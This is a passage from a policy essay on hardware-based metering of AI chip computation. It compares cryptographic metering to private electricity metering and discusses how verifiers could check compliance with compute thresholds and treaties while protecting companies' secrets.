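Governments also have more to hide than households. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that the openness needed to prove compliance may seem to reduce a state's security. They conclude that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would require new verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides trust.

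### Operations differ in precision and purpose

A kilowatt-hour is the same quantity whether it heats water or runs a television, but an operation on 8-bit numbers takes much less work than one on 32-bit numbers. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, an A100 has a peak rate of 19.5 trillion operations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. Its maximum daily count is therefore $1.7 \times 10^{18}$ or $5.4 \times 10^{19}$, depending on the format. The revoked US order counted integer and floating-point operations equally, so a company could have moved closer to or further from the reporting threshold by changing number formats.

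The billing protocol can handle different number formats if the chip makes a separate commitment for each. The rule then works like a time-of-use tariff, with a weight for each format instead of a price for each half-hour. For example, if a chip performs 2 units of 16-bit operations and 4 units of 8-bit operations, and 16-bit operations count double, the weighted total is 8. The verifier can apply the weights to the commitments itself, as a supplier applies prices. The protocol can't determine which weights reflect what the computation contributes to a model, so somebody still has to choose them.

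The purpose of a computation is harder to establish. The AI Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations concerns the training of a single model, but a chip's operation count doesn't show whether the chip was training a model or answering customers' questions. At 40% of capacity, 100,000 H100s perform $10^{25}$ operations in three days whatever they are doing, so the total is weak evidence of whether a company with that many chips has trained a model above the threshold.

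A total is more useful for smaller companies. If a company's metered chips performed fewer than $10^{25}$ operations in a year, it can't have done a training run above the threshold on them that year. The total also includes work that a company might not want to disclose. Ansari describes a loophole in which a company trains a large model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses it to train a smaller model that stays below. A meter would count the training of both models.

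To distinguish training from other work, the verifier would need traffic data or a trusted cluster that reruns samples of the work. Both put more of the operator's secrets at risk than a sum does.

### Totals for a handful of companies

Neighbourhood totals protect a household because many others are in the group, but only a few companies train the largest AI models, so a total would protect each of them less. Suppose five companies use 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 units of compute in a year, a total of 100. If somebody publishes the exact total, the company that used 20 can work out that its four rivals used a total of 80. If the total rises to 130 the next year and only the largest company has enough chips to explain the increase, everybody can guess which company started a large training run.

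Adding noise doesn't solve this. To hide whether the largest company took part, the noise must be scaled to at least that company's 50 units. With an epsilon of 1, it would have a standard deviation of about 71 units, or 71% of the true total. The published figure would be below 50 or above 150 more than a third of the time, and negative about 7% of the time. In the earlier electricity example, the noise for a thousand homes was only 1.8% of the total. Even if all companies were the same size, it would take 71 of them to bring the noise down to 2%.

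A verifier may not need an industry-wide total. A limit usually applies to each company separately, so each one can report its own total confidentially or prove that it is within the limit. Its secrets are then protected by adding up usage across its own chips and over time, rather than by combining its usage with that of competitors.

If governments did want a joint total, masks that cancel in pairs would be a risky choice. Electricity meters fail by accident, but any single company could deliberately withhold its message and make the total meaningless.

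### Where compute may be easier

Unlike households, AI companies buy the devices that would contain the meter. They also have valuable secrets and spend billions of dollars on data centres, so they have a motive to demand private metering and the money to pay for it.

But a company can protect its secrets more cheaply by not having a meter. Under the AI Act, developers report their own figures and don't have to replace those reports with signed counts. If a regulator insisted on measurements, it could follow the British example and collect detailed logs under strict rules on access. Private electricity metering failed mainly because there was a cheaper legal route, and that reason could apply to domestic AI regulation too.

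It applies less to treaties, because a government is unlikely to hand detailed logs to a rival in return for a promise to delete them. Cryptographic metering therefore seems more likely to be adopted by governments that distrust each other than by domestic regulators. But Ansari finds that treaties also have the largest gap between what verification requires and what existing technology can do.

Chips also have shorter lives than electricity meters, which can stay on the wall for 15 years. AI companies replace their chips within a few years to keep up with competitors, so a new feature could spread quickly. However, old chips keep working after new ones arrive. O'Gara and colleagues warn that manufacturers are producing chips without governance features in growing numbers, and that every delay adds to the stock of chips that are hard to govern.

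There may also be a deadline for deploying metered chips. A few governments can impose requirements on nearly all advanced chips because manufacturing is concentrated, but Ansari estimates that this concentration could erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one. Given the development times above, metered chips would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034, so only the fastest schedule would finish in time in the pessimistic scenario.

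For now, Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips and TSMC manufactures most of them, so a few companies could add a meter to nearly the whole supply. Electricity metering lacked this advantage. In this respect Nvidia is more like Apple, which could add privacy-preserving statistics to its own phones, than like a manufacturer of electricity meters. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip makers also have a commercial incentive. If governments trusted the meters, they might have less need to extend export controls, and chip makers could sell to more countries.

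Foreign buyers might see a compulsory meter from an American company as a tool of the US government. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote controls for this reason. A meter that only signs counts should be easier to accept than one that can switch a chip off, but buyers would still have to trust the maker.

The last apparent advantage is that AI companies have plenty of computing power for proofs. They have far more than they need for sums of signed counts, but proofs of the computation itself require much more. Xia and colleagues explain that AI chips owe their speed to circuits for multiplying matrices of short numbers, whereas many proofs use numbers about 256 bits long. Proof programs have run almost entirely on the chips' ordinary integer circuits, and until very recently left the matrix circuits unused. Proofs also have to account for every intermediate value.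 For one step of light fine-tuning on a model with 7 billion parameters, the program allocated about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and fitted on one chip only by handling the layers one at a time. At the thousandfold overhead given earlier, even a very rich company could not prove all its training this way.

### Decide which questions the meter has to answer

Benessa Defend's advice to interview users before choosing a protocol seems at least as important for compute as for electricity. A regulator may need to know whether a company passed a threshold, and a treaty partner may need to know whether a data centre stood idle. Neither necessarily needs hourly counts from every chip. Baker and colleagues support the premise without drawing on electricity metering. They describe translating policy goals into technical rules as an unsolved problem, and warn that a limit on operations may not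 capture the harmful capabilities that governments want to prevent.

O'Gara and colleagues make a good case that engineers should start developing tools that governments can choose to use later, without waiting for an answer. Chips take years to design and nobody can predict which rules will be necessary, so if designers wait for a treaty, the hardware won't be ready when governments need it.

The billing protocol suggests a way to do both, because it keeps the tariff outside the meter. A chip could likewise sign commitments to a few basic counts and leave the limits and weights to be decided later. Its designers would still have to choose which counts to include.

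Because of this flexibility, an agreement needs to specify which sums a verifier may request and limit how many, as with a supplier that applies several tariffs to the same readings. In the example with two number formats, a verifier that learned both the weighted total of 8 and the unweighted total of 6 could work out the count for each format.

### Use sums and trusted devices where they are enough

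The electricity protocols worked best when they proved something simple about numbers that a trusted device had signed. The same approach would suit a compute limit. For harder questions, such as whether a job was a training run, it may be better to run an approved program inside a trusted part of the chip and release only the answer. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) cites systems in which trusted hardware had an overhead of 1.05 to 2.13 times on two older image-recognition networks, far less than the overhead of full zero-knowledge proofs.

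But speed is of little use to a verifier that doesn't trust the device. Trusted hardware may satisfy a domestic regulator, but a rival government would worry about hidden flaws and physical attacks. Germany's gateways also show that a device that performs many calculations needs repeated certification. It would therefore be sensible to keep the trusted part as small as the verifier's question allows. Verifying a limit on total operations requires only counting and signing inside the chip, and the operator's ordinary computers can do the rest.

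### Fit the systems that operators already use

The test on one hundred electricity meters used pairwise masks largely because masked readings fitted into existing messages. By the same reasoning, a compute meter should use counters already built into chips and report through operators' existing cluster management software. O'Gara and colleagues consider methods that work with existing chips especially valuable because redesigned chips could take years to reach production.

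However, existing systems can lack the tamper resistance that a verifier needs. Users can reset today's performance counters, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* states that tamper-resistant ways to read them do not yet exist. The masking protocol was likewise easy to install but fragile.

The best compromise is probably to keep familiar units and message formats but change where the numbers come from. Operators could begin with ordinary counters to test the reports, as long as nobody relies on those counters to detect determined cheating. Later chips could send the same reports with signed commitments from a protected counter.

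### Agree on a standard before mass production

Dutch network operators twice introduced new meters without private totals after a prototype had worked. Chip makers could repeat this mistake if they leave metering until after the next large round of orders. For different reasons, Ansari similarly argues that countries should begin coordinating standards for chip registries and hardware security now, before the more ambitious mechanisms are ready.

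Standardising early also has risks. No chip maker has a working on-chip meter that has withstood physical attacks, and a standard could lock in a design with a serious flaw. Ansari warns governments not to pass laws that assume such mechanisms already exist. A rule nobody can enforce would damage the regulator's credibility.

These positions are compatible if the early standard covers only the parts that are unlikely to change. It could specify a unique identity and signing key for each chip, the quantities the chip counts, and the form of the signed report. Limits, weights and reporting periods could remain outside the chip. Nvidia already builds keys into the H100 during manufacture, but the chip still needs a protected counter that its owner can't reset, which is difficult to add after it leaves the factory.
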